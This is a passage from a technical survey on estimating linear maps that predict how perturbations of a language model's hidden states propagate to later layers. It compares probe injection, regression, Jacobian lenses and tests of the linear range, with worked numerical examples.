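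A linear map can also be estimated without injections. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, ran a model on ordinary text, collected each token's hidden state at an early and a later layer, and fitted a linear map from the first to the second. This takes little compute (under 50 GPU-hours) and uses only states the model itself produces. When the two layers were close together, the map explained more than 95% of the variance in many features of the later state.

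A regression can predict the later state accurately and still mispredict how that state responds to a change. Suppose another token holds a number c, which an early layer has already copied into h, so that h = c. Later layers attend to that token again and add 2c, so the later state is z = h + 2c. Across prompts, z always equals 3h, so regressing z on h gives a slope of 3. But if the experimenter adds 1 to h and leaves the other token alone, z rises by only 1.

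*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) writes this problem as an exact identity, in which the difference between two runs is the effect of swapping the last token's state with the rest of the context held fixed, plus the effect of changing that context with the last token's state held fixed. Only the first effect belongs in a single-token transport map. Szablewski and Masiak intervened to check their maps by replacing later states with predicted ones. For predictions ten layers ahead, perplexity rose by only 7.1% as much as it did when those states were set to zero. This confirms that the maps predict states well, but it does not measure the response to an added vector.

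Differences between real states are still good probes if the experimenter injects them. To do this, the experimenter adds the difference between two prompts' states at layer l to the state of a single prompt at that layer and records the resulting downstream representations.

### Vectors from many tasks

A set of hidden-state task vectors covers directions known to change the model's answers. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of seven tasks. Vectors for the same task were similar, and vectors for different tasks mostly were not. The exception was the pair SNLI and RTE, which are both about whether one sentence follows from another and use the labels "true" and "false". The SNLI vector reached 46% accuracy on RTE and at most 1.3% on the other five tasks.

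So the 35 vectors supply roughly seven distinct directions, far fewer than 4,096. They work better as centres for noise. If each probe is one of seven orthogonal task vectors of equal length plus noise of half that length, the second moment along each task vector is 4d/7 + 1, or about 2,342, times that in any direction orthogonal to all seven (again calculated from the covariance formula). This ratio is about a seventh of what a single vector gives, and the fit now favours directions that somebody may want to use. Each new task requires training another vector, and its labels should differ from those already in the set.

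### Probes that start in the weights

The experimenter can also change the weights, run the edited model, and record both the shift at layer l and the change downstream. Such an edit shifts the representation at every token, so for a single-token map it is cleaner to save the shift at one token and inject it there in the original model.

Gaussian noise in a matrix that writes into the residual stream produces isotropic noise in the hidden state. Let D be a change to the matrix with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance σ², and let x be the matrix's input at some token. The shift Dx then has independent coordinates, each with variance σ²‖x‖², so the noise scales with the length of the input. The covariance between the shifts at two tokens is proportional to the dot product of their inputs, so tokens with similar inputs receive similar shifts. For a single-token map, there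 is little reason to perturb the weights instead of adding this noise directly to the hidden state. Perturbing the weights makes more sense when the experimenter wants realistic perturbations of all tokens at once.

Gradient steps are much more selective, since they follow the directions in which training would move the model. They also leave most of the hidden space untouched, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found in their four-layer transformer. Successive steps are better probes than repeated gradients at the starting point. For the LoRA adapters, the first ten retraining steps contained about 77% of the eventual weight change, compared with about 15% for a subspace built from gradients at the starting checkpoint. The useful directions also change during training, so probes collected at one checkpoint may soon be out of date. In the four-layer model, the overlap between the current and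 initial gradient subspaces fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps.

Weight task vectors are the edits that people most want to predict, but each one takes a training run. A single task vector gives a different shift on every prompt, but the shifts from a LoRA change cover only a few directions, so using more prompts adds few useful probes. The shifts from the fine-tunes in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* were almost all parallel, so using those fine-tunes as probes would cause the rank-one failure again.

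To make a contrastive weight vector, the experimenter trains one copy of the model on examples of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and another on examples of its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. This largely cancels whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples. The result is closer to a change in the behaviour alone, just as a contrastive hidden-state direction is closer to a single concept than a raw hidden state is. Each vector requires two training runs, and the opposite of a behaviour is not always easy to define. These vectors are too few to fit a map, so they are probably best used as test cases.

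### Length, token position and prompts

In Yang and colleagues' scheme, training sets the length of τ and every probe is about 12% longer than τ, so the size of the perturbation relative to the hidden states can differ between layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) instead multiplies a unit vector by the typical length of the hidden states at the layer and by a chosen strength. At any layer, a strength of 0.1 then gives a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical hidden state, which makes maps from different layers easier to compare.

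Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead fix the angle of a rotation, which leaves the length of the hidden state unchanged. But the rotation also subtracts part of the original state. At 30°, the probe is the sum of a vector in the new direction, half as long as the state, and −0.134 times the state. Anyone fitting a map to such data has to use the full difference between the rotated and original states as Δh.

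Rounding sets a lower limit on the length of a perturbation. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, in which neighbouring numbers differ by up to about 0.1% or 0.8%, depending on the format, so a smaller change to a weight may be lost to rounding. The upper limit depends on where the change in the representation stops being proportional to the perturbation, so it is worth testing some directions at several lengths to find it.

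The probe perturbation should cover the same token positions as the edit that the map is for, which means the last token for a hidden-state task vector and every token for a bias change. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* uses an intermediate span, adding the same vector to all the tokens of one sentence. For a general weight edit, each token should get the shift that the edit produces there.

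Yang and colleagues fit their map on film-review prompts that all end in "Sentiment:". The prompts differ little from one another, which makes the fit less noisy, but the resulting map is a weak basis for predictions on other text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used 30 five-token prompts from web text, and their main result also held on English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The size of the response varied substantially from prompt to prompt, however, and in a least-squares fit the prompts with the largest responses would have the most influence.

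With a fixed number of runs, using a new direction on each new prompt tests the most directions and prompts, but differences between prompts are then indistinguishable from errors in the map. Repeating a few of the directions on many prompts makes it possible to tell them apart. Each prompt's run without an injection can serve as the baseline for every probe on that prompt.

### Which probes to hold out

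The experimenter has to set some probes aside before fitting, and choosing them at random makes the test too easy. In the noise scheme, any two probes have a cosine of about 0.8 because both contain τ, and the noise makes up only a fifth of each probe's squared length. If the later layers respond equally strongly in every direction, the useless rank-one map would predict the response to τ correctly and miss only the response to the noise, so it would explain about 80% of the squared response on new probes of the same kind.

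A harder test uses vectors orthogonal to τ. With vectors from several tasks, it makes sense to hold out whole tasks, since another training run for the same task gives nearly the same vector. It also makes sense to keep related tasks, such as SNLI and RTE, on the same side of the split. Both members of a plus-and-minus pair belong on the same side too, as do steps from the same training run. Some prompts should come from a dataset not used in the fit. If the map is meant for weight edits, the held-out set should include weight shifts from real fine-tunes, even if the fit used only noise probes.

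## Fitting the map, or computing it by differentiation

Once the experimenter has recorded the responses to the probes, estimating A is an ordinary regression problem. The experimenter can also skip the injections and compute the derivatives of the later state directly with the model's training software. The two methods can give different matrices because only the fitted matrix depends on the length of the probes.

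### Least squares and the ridge penalty

Put the n probes in the rows of an n × d matrix P, and the recorded changes in the later state in the rows of a matrix R. Least squares picks the A that minimises

‖PAᵀ − R‖²

which is the sum of the squares of all the prediction errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Aᵀ = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀR

The inverse exists only if the probes span all d dimensions, so this takes at least d probes. Ridge regression adds k‖A‖² to the objective, and the solution becomes

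Aᵀ = (PᵀP + kI)⁻¹PᵀR

This inverse exists for any k above zero, however few probes there are.

In an invented example with d = 2, the task vector is (2, 0) and the true map A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2). Injecting only the task vector recovers the first column of A, (1, 0), but leaves the estimate of the second column at zero, as in the earlier rank-one example.

If the probes are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), the responses are (2.5, 2) and (1.5, −2). PᵀP is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, and PᵀR has rows (8, 0) and (1, 4). Dividing the first row of PᵀR by 8 and the second by 2 gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), the two columns of the true map.

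With a ridge penalty of k = 2, the divisors become 10 and 4, and the fitted columns become (0.8, 0) and (0.25, 1). The penalty multiplies the first column by 0.8 and the second by 0.5. The second column shrinks more because the probes extend less far in that direction.

The penalty pulls A towards zero, but the identity makes more sense as a default because a residual stream carries an added vector forward unchanged. Penalising ‖A − I‖² instead amounts to subtracting each probe from its response before the fit and adding the identity to the fitted map afterwards. In the example, the columns become (1, 0) and (0.25, 1.5), both at least as close to the true columns as before. This correction assumes that the experimenter records the later state before the model's final normalisation, which rescales it.

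For d = 4,096, the closed form takes about 160 billion arithmetic operations, a fraction of a second on a current graphics processor. PᵀP and PᵀR are sums over probes, so the experimenter can add each probe's contribution as it comes in instead of storing all the probes.

### Fitting by gradient descent

Yang and colleagues use the closed form in their theory but fit the matrix in practice with Adam, a standard gradient-descent optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00005. In the usual implementation of Adam, weight decay adds a multiple of the matrix to its gradient, just as a ridge penalty does, so a fully converged run should end at the ridge solution.

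The strength of that penalty depends on whether the loss sums the squared errors or averages them over all entries. With 1,000 probes and d = 4,096, a weight decay of 0.00005 corresponds to k = 0.000025 for the sum but to a k of about 102 for the mean. Yang and colleagues call their objective a mean squared error but write it as a sum, so anyone reproducing the fit should check which one the code computes.

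A bigger worry is that gradient descent can converge much more slowly in some directions than in others. In the two-dimensional example, plain gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the error in the first column by 0.2 each step and the error in the second by 0.8. After five steps, the first column is 99.97% fitted and the second only 67%. With noise half as long as the task vector and d = 4,096, the corresponding imbalance is 16,385 to 1. If the step size is ideal for the direction of the task vector, halving the error in any other direction takes about 11,400 steps. Adam adapts its step size for each entry of the matrix, which changes these figures but doesn't remove the imbalance between directions of the probes. In directions that the optimiser has barely fitted, the matrix stays close to its starting values. The closed form is fast and doesn't have this problem, so there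 is little reason to use an optimiser for this objective.

### Mapping whole states

Yang and colleagues also fit a second matrix, which maps the perturbed hidden state, h + Δh, to the final state, without subtracting the unperturbed run from either. They fit it with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the matrix directly instead of through the gradient, so the result need not be the ridge solution. They then add the task vector to new prompts' hidden states, apply the map, and check whether the unembedding matrix gives the right label more often than it does without the map.

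A matrix can do well at this without describing the effect of a perturbation, because the differences between prompts may be much larger than the perturbations. In the earlier example of a map fitted to observed states, the later state was 3h on every prompt, but an injected perturbation δ raised it only by δ. A regression that includes the perturbed states has input h + δ and target 3h + δ. If h has a standard deviation of 10 and δ a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope is 2.98 and the fit explains 99.6% of the variance. The true slope for δ is 1, so the fitted slope overstates the effect of the perturbation almost threefold.

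Subtracting the unperturbed run removes 3h from the target, and regressing the difference on δ gives a slope of exactly 1. The second matrix therefore supports Yang and colleagues' claim that final states are close to a linear function of earlier states, but only the first matrix estimates the transport map.

### Low-rank fits

If an experimenter expects later layers to respond to only a few directions in the hidden state, it is natural to restrict the rank of A − I rather than the rank of A, because the identity already has full rank.

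The true map in the example happens to have this form. A − I has rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 1), so it has rank one and its output depends only on the second coordinate. A rank-one fit to A − I can therefore be exact. In contrast, the best rank-one approximation to A itself maps the task vector to about (0.19, 0.59), when the true response is (2, 0).

To fit a matrix of rank r, the experimenter first fits A − I by least squares, then finds the r directions in which the fitted matrix's predicted responses vary most, and projects the fit onto them. For r = 64 and d = 4,096, the result has about 524,000 free parameters instead of 16.8 million, so it picks up less noise.

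It still takes d probes, because fewer would leave some direction of the input untested, and a rank-r matrix can respond to that direction in any way. Keeping only a few coordinates of the output doesn't reduce the number either, because regressing even a single logit on the probes leaves d unknowns, and each run supplies one equation.

### Objectives on output probabilities

Squared error counts every coordinate of the later state equally, although the model's answer may depend on very few of them. One can instead choose the matrix that best reproduces the model's output probabilities.

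Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, start from such an objective. They want a vector that affects the model's answer in the same way as worked examples in the prompt. They measure how well a vector does this by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities the model gives with the examples and those it gives with the vector instead, averaged over queries. The divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Across four earlier kinds of task vector, lower divergence went with higher accuracy.

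Minimising the divergence directly has no closed-form solution. Kwon and colleagues therefore minimise the squared distance between the final hidden states, and prove that

divergence ≤ C₁C₂ √(mean squared distance)

where C₁ bounds the size of the unembedding matrix and C₂ bounds how fast the log-probabilities change with the logits. The bound works in one direction only. With two labels, the probabilities depend on nothing but the difference between two logits, so an error orthogonal to the difference between their unembedding rows adds to the squared distance and leaves the divergence unchanged. The bound is also loose for small errors, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the error and the bound only in proportion to it.

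Their method, the Linear Task Vector, computes a different vector for each query:

v = Wh

Here h is the final hidden state without examples, and the model adds v to it before computing the logits. (Yang and colleagues use the same abbreviation, LTV, for their trained vectors, which do not depend on the query.) To fit W, Kwon and colleagues run 256 unlabelled queries with and without 30 examples in the prompt. They then use ridge regression with a penalty of 5 to predict the difference between the two final states from the state without examples. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, has d = 4,096, so the penalty is essential, and W can have a rank of at most 256. The same solution also has the form

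W = Y(HᵀH + kI)⁻¹Hᵀ

where the columns of H are the states and those of Y are the differences. Only a 256 × 256 matrix needs inverting, a shortcut that works equally well for a transport map with few probes.

On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this map with a fixed vector and with a small neural network, averaging over eight classification datasets:

| How v depends on the query | Accuracy | Divergence |
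|---|---|---|
| Same vector for every query | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linear map | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| Two-layer network | 77.7% | 0.132 |

In their main experiments, the same model reached 63.5% accuracy with no examples and no vector, and 82.7% with examples. The fixed vector, which is the average difference between the states, therefore made the model worse. A 16-layer network raised accuracy to 79.4% but took about 5.5 times as long to prepare as the linear map. Ridge penalties from 1 to 10 gave the same accuracy, while cutting the number of queries from 256 to 64 lowered accuracy by three points.

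Kwon and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's weights, on the same squared-error objective. With ten examples in the prompt, the linear map was more accurate than the adapter and faster to fit. With 30 or 50 examples, the adapter was more accurate but took roughly three times as long to fit.

These results are good for the purpose, but W is not a transport map. It takes the final-layer state without the examples and predicts how the examples would have changed it. Kwon and colleagues inject nothing during the fit. W does not predict the response to an arbitrary vector, for the same reason that a map between whole states does not.

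The tuned lens has a similar weakness. It trains a linear map for each layer so that the mapped state reproduces the model's own output distribution. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this objective correlational and reports that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

A transport map can have a probability objective too. The experimenter would compare the perturbed model's probabilities with those computed from z + AΔh. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, give the first-order link between the final state and the probabilities:

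Δo ≈ (diag(o) − ooᵀ) U Δz

where o is the vector of probabilities, diag(o) is the diagonal matrix with those probabilities on it, U is the unembedding matrix and Δz is a change in the state that U multiplies. With two tokens, the probability of the first changes by o₁(1 − o₁) times the change in the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. A fit that minimises the divergence would therefore give small logit errors on undecided prompts about 25 times the weight of those on confident ones.

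This is useful if only the model's answer matters. However, A has no closed form, and with two labels the data constrain only one direction of the later state, so the penalty or the starting point determines the rest of A.

### What differentiation costs

Training software computes derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, by applying the chain rule to every operation in the model. A forward-mode pass takes a vector Δh at the early layer and returns JΔh, the first-order change in the later state. A backward pass takes a direction w in the later state and returns wᵀJ, whose product with any Δh is the first-order change in wᵀz. In the two-dimensional example, a forward-mode pass on (2, 0) returns (2, 0), and a backward pass from the second coordinate of the later state returns (0, 2), the second row of the map.

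Either kind of pass costs a small multiple of an ordinary run. A full Jacobian takes d of them for each prompt, one per column or one per row, so the total depends heavily on how much of the matrix the experimenter needs. For d = 4,096:

| What the experimenter wants | Passes or runs |
|---|---|
| First-order response to one vector on 1,000 prompts | 1,000 forward-mode passes |
| First-order effect of all vectors on one logit, 1,000 prompts | 1,000 backward passes |
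| Average of the full Jacobian over 1,000 prompts | 4.1 million passes of either kind |
| Map fitted to injections, a new probe on each prompt | At least 4,096 perturbed runs, plus the unperturbed ones |

A backward pass also computes the derivatives with respect to every earlier layer and token, so the 4.1 million passes would give the average Jacobians for all starting layers.

Two methods can reduce the number of passes. If only the average matters, each prompt can supply a different set of rows. Computing 100 rows on each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 passes and averages each row over about 24 prompts. If J − I has rank 64 on some prompt, 64 forward-mode passes with random vectors find the directions in which the later state responds, and 64 backward passes from those directions supply the rest of the matrix. Injections alone cannot recover the matrix this way because they have no equivalent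 of the backward pass.

The full matrix is often unnecessary. For example, the reconstructed task vector of Yang and colleagues requires only one combination of the map's rows. If the map is an averaged Jacobian, one backward pass per prompt from the sum of the unembedding rows for "positive" and "negative" would give that combination. For a weight edit, a forward-mode pass can start from a change D in the weights and compute the first-order change in the later state, including the contributions of all tokens, without forming the matrix.

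The software can also detach chosen quantities, which means treating them as constants while it differentiates. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a detached Jacobian to decompose the computation of the predicted embedding vector in Llama 3.2 3B. Such a matrix can reproduce the model's output and still give the wrong response to a perturbation. For example, the earlier toy function z = h + 0.1h² equals (1 + 0.1h) × h. At h = 2, detaching the bracket gives a slope of 1.2, which reproduces the output exactly (1.2 × 2 = 2.4). The true slope is 1.4, because the bracket also changes with h. A transport map for perturbations therefore needs the ordinary Jacobian.

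### Averaging Jacobians over prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (the work of Gurnee and colleagues) describes the largest application of averaged Jacobians, a tool named the Jacobian lens. For each layer it computes

J̄ = average of ∂z_t′ / ∂h_t

where h_t is the hidden state of token t at that layer and z_t′ is the final-layer state of token t′. The average runs over all source tokens t, all target tokens t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts that resemble training text. Backpropagation from the final layer supplies the derivatives. Multiplying a hidden state by J̄, normalising the result and applying the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to produce.

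Replacing J̄ with the identity gives an older tool, the logit lens. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier layers, where only the Jacobian lens gives readable words. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's output is also mostly noise.

The same paper mentions a narrower precedent, in which Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to derive a separate linear map for each relation. The map for "plays instrument", for example, takes the representation of "Miles Davis" to that of "trumpet".

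*U-Space* (2026) uses the same kind of mean Jacobian, estimated on neutral, unlabelled prompts, to study uncertainty in language models. The matrix depends on the model checkpoint but not on the task, so the experimenter computes it once per checkpoint and reuses it across tasks.

However, the lens matrix differs from a single-token transport map because it averages over pairs of positions. The residual stream carries a change forward only at its own token, so the identity appears in ∂z_t′/∂h_t only when t′ = t. In a text of 100 tokens, this holds for only 100 of the 5,050 pairs in the average, about 2%. If all pairs count equally, the identity almost vanishes from J̄, although it may be the largest part of the response at the perturbed token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) similarly notes that J̄ compresses all the position-to-position Jacobians into one matrix, even though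 the sensitivity varies between positions.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that includes only effects on the present token and another that holds the attention patterns fixed. They report that their qualitative results hold for both. The present-token variant is the closest to what Yang and colleagues estimate. The fixed-attention variant omits any effect of a perturbation on where the heads attend.

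Averaging over prompts causes a separate problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". For example, if one prompt's Jacobian rotates the plane by 60° and another's rotates it by −60°, both preserve the length of every vector, but their average halves every length and rotates nothing. Ostrow and colleagues compared average and individual Jacobians from a layer halfway through the model to the final layer, using four open models and prompts that included encyclopedia articles, Python code and news. The averages' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

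They also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a vector v of length 1,

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor is the average length of the response. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree in direction. ρ_τ measures this agreement across distances between source and target token, and ρ_c measures it across contexts. For instance, if v always causes a response of length 1, but the response lies along one axis in half the contexts and along a perpendicular axis in the other half, then ρ_c is 0.71. In J̄, v then ranks below a vector that causes a response of length 0.8 in the same direction everywhere.

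In a toy task, Ostrow and colleagues varied how long a token stays informative and how quickly the hidden variable rotates from one token to the next. The lens's response changed as the formula predicts, both for an ideal statistical predictor and for a small trained transformer. A regression that pools many prompts also averages over them, so a fitted transport map will understate any direction whose effect depends on context. An experimenter cannot tell from either kind of map alone whether a small entry means that a direction has little effect on any prompt or that its effect varies between prompts.

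### What regression estimates when the response is curved

If the probes are tiny, independent of the prompts and equally spread over all directions, then regression and differentiation estimate the same thing, the average Jacobian. With longer probes the answers separate. Take a single coordinate with the response

r(a) = a − 0.1a³

to a probe of size a. The derivative is 1 − 0.3a², so the tangent slope at zero is 1. Probes at +1 and −1 give responses of +0.9 and −0.9, and the fitted slope is 0.9. This is the derivative averaged over the whole path from 0 to 1, and it predicts the effect of a step of size 1 exactly, which the tangent does not.

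With probes from a standard Gaussian distribution, the least-squares slope is the average of a × r(a) divided by the average of a². The average of a² is 1 and that of a⁴ is 3, so the slope is 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The average derivative over the same probes is 1 − 0.3 × 1, which is also 0.7. The agreement is an instance of Stein's identity. For a standard Gaussian variable and any reasonably smooth function,

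average of a × r(a) = average of r′(a)

In d dimensions, the identity implies that regression on isotropic Gaussian noise around h estimates the Jacobian averaged over that noise, without computing derivatives. Yang and colleagues fix the length of their noise vectors, so the noise is not exactly Gaussian, but the difference is small because the length of a Gaussian vector in 4,096 dimensions varies by only about 1%. However, their probes are centred on the task vector, so the identity applies only if the regression includes a constant term, which theirs omits.

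The identity fails for other distributions:

| Probes | Fitted slope | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Very close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 in eight cases out of nine, otherwise +3 or −3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The last three sets of probes all have variance 1. In the last set, the few probes at +3 and −3 determine the fit. They lie well past the peak of the curve, and the response at a = 3 has fallen to 0.3.

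Ostrow and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues recently used Stein's identity to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares map from hidden states to outputs. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection does not apply to injected noise, because the experimenter chooses its distribution.

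Isotropic noise hardly tests the curvature along any single direction. When the noise is half as long as the task vector, its component along the task vector's direction is typically only 1/128 of the vector's length. If r(a) describes the response along that direction, with a = 1 for the full vector, then noise centred on the unperturbed state gives a slope of 0.99998, while injecting the full vector gives 0.9.

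The choice of method therefore depends on the perturbation whose effect the map has to predict. For small edits, or when only a few logits matter, differentiation is exact and doesn't require choosing a probe length. For a full-length task vector, it is better to fit the map to probes of about the same length in the same direction, although the resulting matrix is not a derivative at any one point.

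## How large a perturbation the map can cover

A fitted map gives a prediction for a perturbation of any size, but the prediction is useful only while the response stays roughly proportional to the perturbation. The linear range is the range of sizes for which this holds. It depends on the direction of the perturbation, the prompt and the quantity measured, so no single figure applies to a whole model.

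### Odd and even parts

Take a direction v of length 1 and a size s, and run the model from h + sv, from h − sv and from h. The odd part of the response is

O(s) = ½[F(h + sv) − F(h − sv)]

and the even part is

E(s) = ½[F(h + sv) + F(h − sv)] − F(h)

Both are vectors of d numbers, and they add up to the response to +sv. For a smooth F, expanding in powers of s gives

O(s) = s Jv + (s³/6) F‴[v, v, v] + …

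E(s) = (s²/2) F″[v, v] + …

where F″ and F‴ are the second and third derivatives along v. A linear map can represent only the term s Jv. The whole of the even part is therefore error, and so is the cubic term in the odd part. The length of E(s) divided by the length of O(s) is a simple measure of curvature.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use the same split for the loss L under a weight change σδ, where δ is random Gaussian noise and σ sets its size:

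L_odd = ½[L(θ + σδ) − L(θ − σδ)]

L_even = ½[L(θ + σδ) + L(θ − σδ) − 2L(θ)]

For a small numerical case, take a single coordinate with the invented response r(a) = a + 0.2a² − 0.1a³ to a perturbation of size a:

| Size a | Response to +a | Response to −a | Odd part | Even part | Even ÷ odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1019 | −0.0979 | 0.0999 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5375 | −0.4375 | 0.4875 | 0.05 | 10% |
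| 1 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 67% |

The slope at zero is 1, so the linear estimate for a = 2 is 2.0. This matches the response only because the quadratic and cubic errors, each 0.8 in size, cancel. At a = −2 the errors add, and the response is −0.4 instead of −2. Injecting only +2 would therefore wrongly suggest that the response is linear at that size.

### Doubling and additivity

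The experimenter repeats the split, doubling the size of the perturbation each time. Inside the linear range, the odd part doubles and the even part quadruples with each step. In the example, the odd part grows by a factor of 1.85 from a = 0.5 to a = 1, but only by 1.33 from a = 1 to a = 2. Without the term 0.2a², the even part would be zero at every size, and only the doubling test would reveal the curvature. If the experimenter tolerates an even part up to a tenth as large as the odd part, the linear range in this example ends near a = 0.5.

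Both tests use one direction at a time. To test additivity, the experimenter injects u and v separately and then together, and computes

r(u + v) − r(u) − r(v)

To leading order, the difference between the effect of injecting u and v together and the sum of their separate effects is F″[u, v], the interaction between the two. The product of a gate and a value, as in a gated MLP, shows why it is necessary to test directions together. The product is linear in each factor, so a direction that changes only the gate and one that changes only the value both pass the other tests perfectly. The product of the two changes appears only when both directions are injected together.

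The length of E(s) can also be misleading. Suppose the odd part has length 10 and the even part 0.5, a ratio of 5%. If the odd part raises the logit difference between two labels by 1 and the even part raises it by another 0.5, curvature accounts for a third of the increase. The split is therefore worth computing for the logits of interest as well as for the whole state.

The error that normalisation causes in the linear estimate is a rough guide to which sizes to try. If a perturbation is at right angles to the hidden state and t times as long, normalising the perturbed state to length 1 gives a sideways movement of t/√(1 + t²), while the linear estimate is t. The estimate is 0.5% too high at t = 0.1, 12% too high at t = 0.5 and 41% too high at t = 1. The total error may be smaller, because the unnormalised copy in the residual stream has no such error. Even so, a perturbation half as long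 as the hidden state is large for the layers that take that state as input.

At the small end of the sweep, rounding error looks like curvature. It affects the even part first, because that part is a small difference between large numbers. In the example, the even part is 0.00002 at a = 0.01, but neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart in the 16-bit format FP16. Repeating the smallest injections in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether an apparent nonlinearity is real. Rounding can also change the perturbation itself. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) construct each perturbed state in 32 bits, round it to 16, and use the difference that remains as the size of the perturbation.

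### Loss under random weight noise

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko varied the perturbation size σ on Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that the linear part of the loss dominated near σ = 0.0001. Above that, curvature dominated, and at still larger sizes every direction increased the loss.

The results also varied by task, even with the same model. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a description), many directions were linear or convex. On ARC-Easy (school science questions), concave directions, those with negative L_even, dominated at every size. These ranges therefore apply to a specific combination of model and task.

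Curvature overtakes the linear part so early under random noise because its average effect adds up over all the weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove that the linear effect of the noise has a typical size of σ times the length of the gradient, however many weights there are. The average of L_even is, to leading order, σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all the weights, which can be large. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the second derivatives add up to 5,000. At σ = 0.0001, L_odd is typically about 0.0001 and L_even averages 0.000025. At σ = 0.001, they are 0.001 and 0.0025.

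These figures do not apply to a gradient step. With 500 million weights, noise of σ = 0.0001 has a total length of about 2.2, but its component along the gradient is only about 0.0001. A gradient step lies entirely along the gradient, where the curvature is different, so its linear range has to be measured in a separate sweep.

The range for the loss is also different from the range for hidden states, because the loss curves even when the logits respond linearly. Suppose two labels have equal logits and a perturbation changes their difference by 1 in either direction. The loss goes from 0.693 to 0.313 or 1.313. L_odd is then −0.5 and L_even is 0.12, an apparent curvature of 24% that comes entirely from the loss function. The loss can also respond more linearly than the hidden state, since it may be insensitive to a part of the hidden state that responds very nonlinearly. The sweep on Qwen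 therefore gives the range for predicting loss changes, and the range of a transport map on the same model could be wider or narrower.

### Changed top tokens

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested the linear approximation on logits. They were investigating Gan and Isola's claim that many task experts lie close to a language model's weights and can be found by adding random noise. Dufour and colleagues obtained similar gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding fixed random numbers to the logits. They then asked to what extent weight noise acts through a first-order change in the logits.

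They took OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and prompts from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and drew 32 random perturbations of all the weights. For each one, forward-mode differentiation gave the exact first-order change in the logits. They compared this with the logits of the actual perturbed model on the same fixed text, which consisted of a prompt and the original model's answer. They considered only positions where the perturbation changed the token with the highest logit, and counted how often the linearised logits gave the same new token:

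| Noise σ | Changed top tokens reproduced (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% (±1.9) |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% (±2.0) |
| 0.001 | 89.7% (±2.1) |
| 0.002 | 75.9% (±2.6) |
| 0.004 | 47.2% (±2.1) |
| 0.006 | 25.3% (±1.4) |

Gan and Isola's main experiments with full-weight noise use σ = 0.001, but they also drew perturbations at σ = 0.002 and 0.003. For some of these larger perturbations, 89.7% is clearly too high an estimate of how well the linear account holds.

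A linearised model that predicted no change would score zero on this test, but one that predicted the wrong size of change could still score well. If the top token's logit leads by 0.1 and the noise raises the runner-up's by 0.3, an estimate of 0.15 gives the right new token despite being half the true effect. The score also leaves out positions where the linearised logits change the top token and the real ones do not. A transport map could therefore do well on top tokens and still predict logits poorly.

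The linear approximation remained accurate at ten times the noise level that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko identified. The models differ in size, but the choice of measurement probably matters too. A loss averages over many examples, so linear effects with opposite signs cancel, while curvature effects remain because they mostly have the same sign. Measuring the top token at one position involves no such averaging.

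### Length and direction of the later state

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, perturbed a single token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tracked the length of the resulting change in the hidden states through the layers. This length grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers.

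In the middle layers, the length of the change followed a power of the initial perturbation's size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 would mean that the change is proportional to the initial perturbation. At 0.993, making the initial perturbation 100 times larger makes the later change about 97 times larger. The exponent applies at a single layer and doesn't measure how the perturbation grows over depth. For the smallest perturbations, the later change stayed at a constant level instead of following this relation, which Jaca and colleagues attribute to 16-bit rounding.

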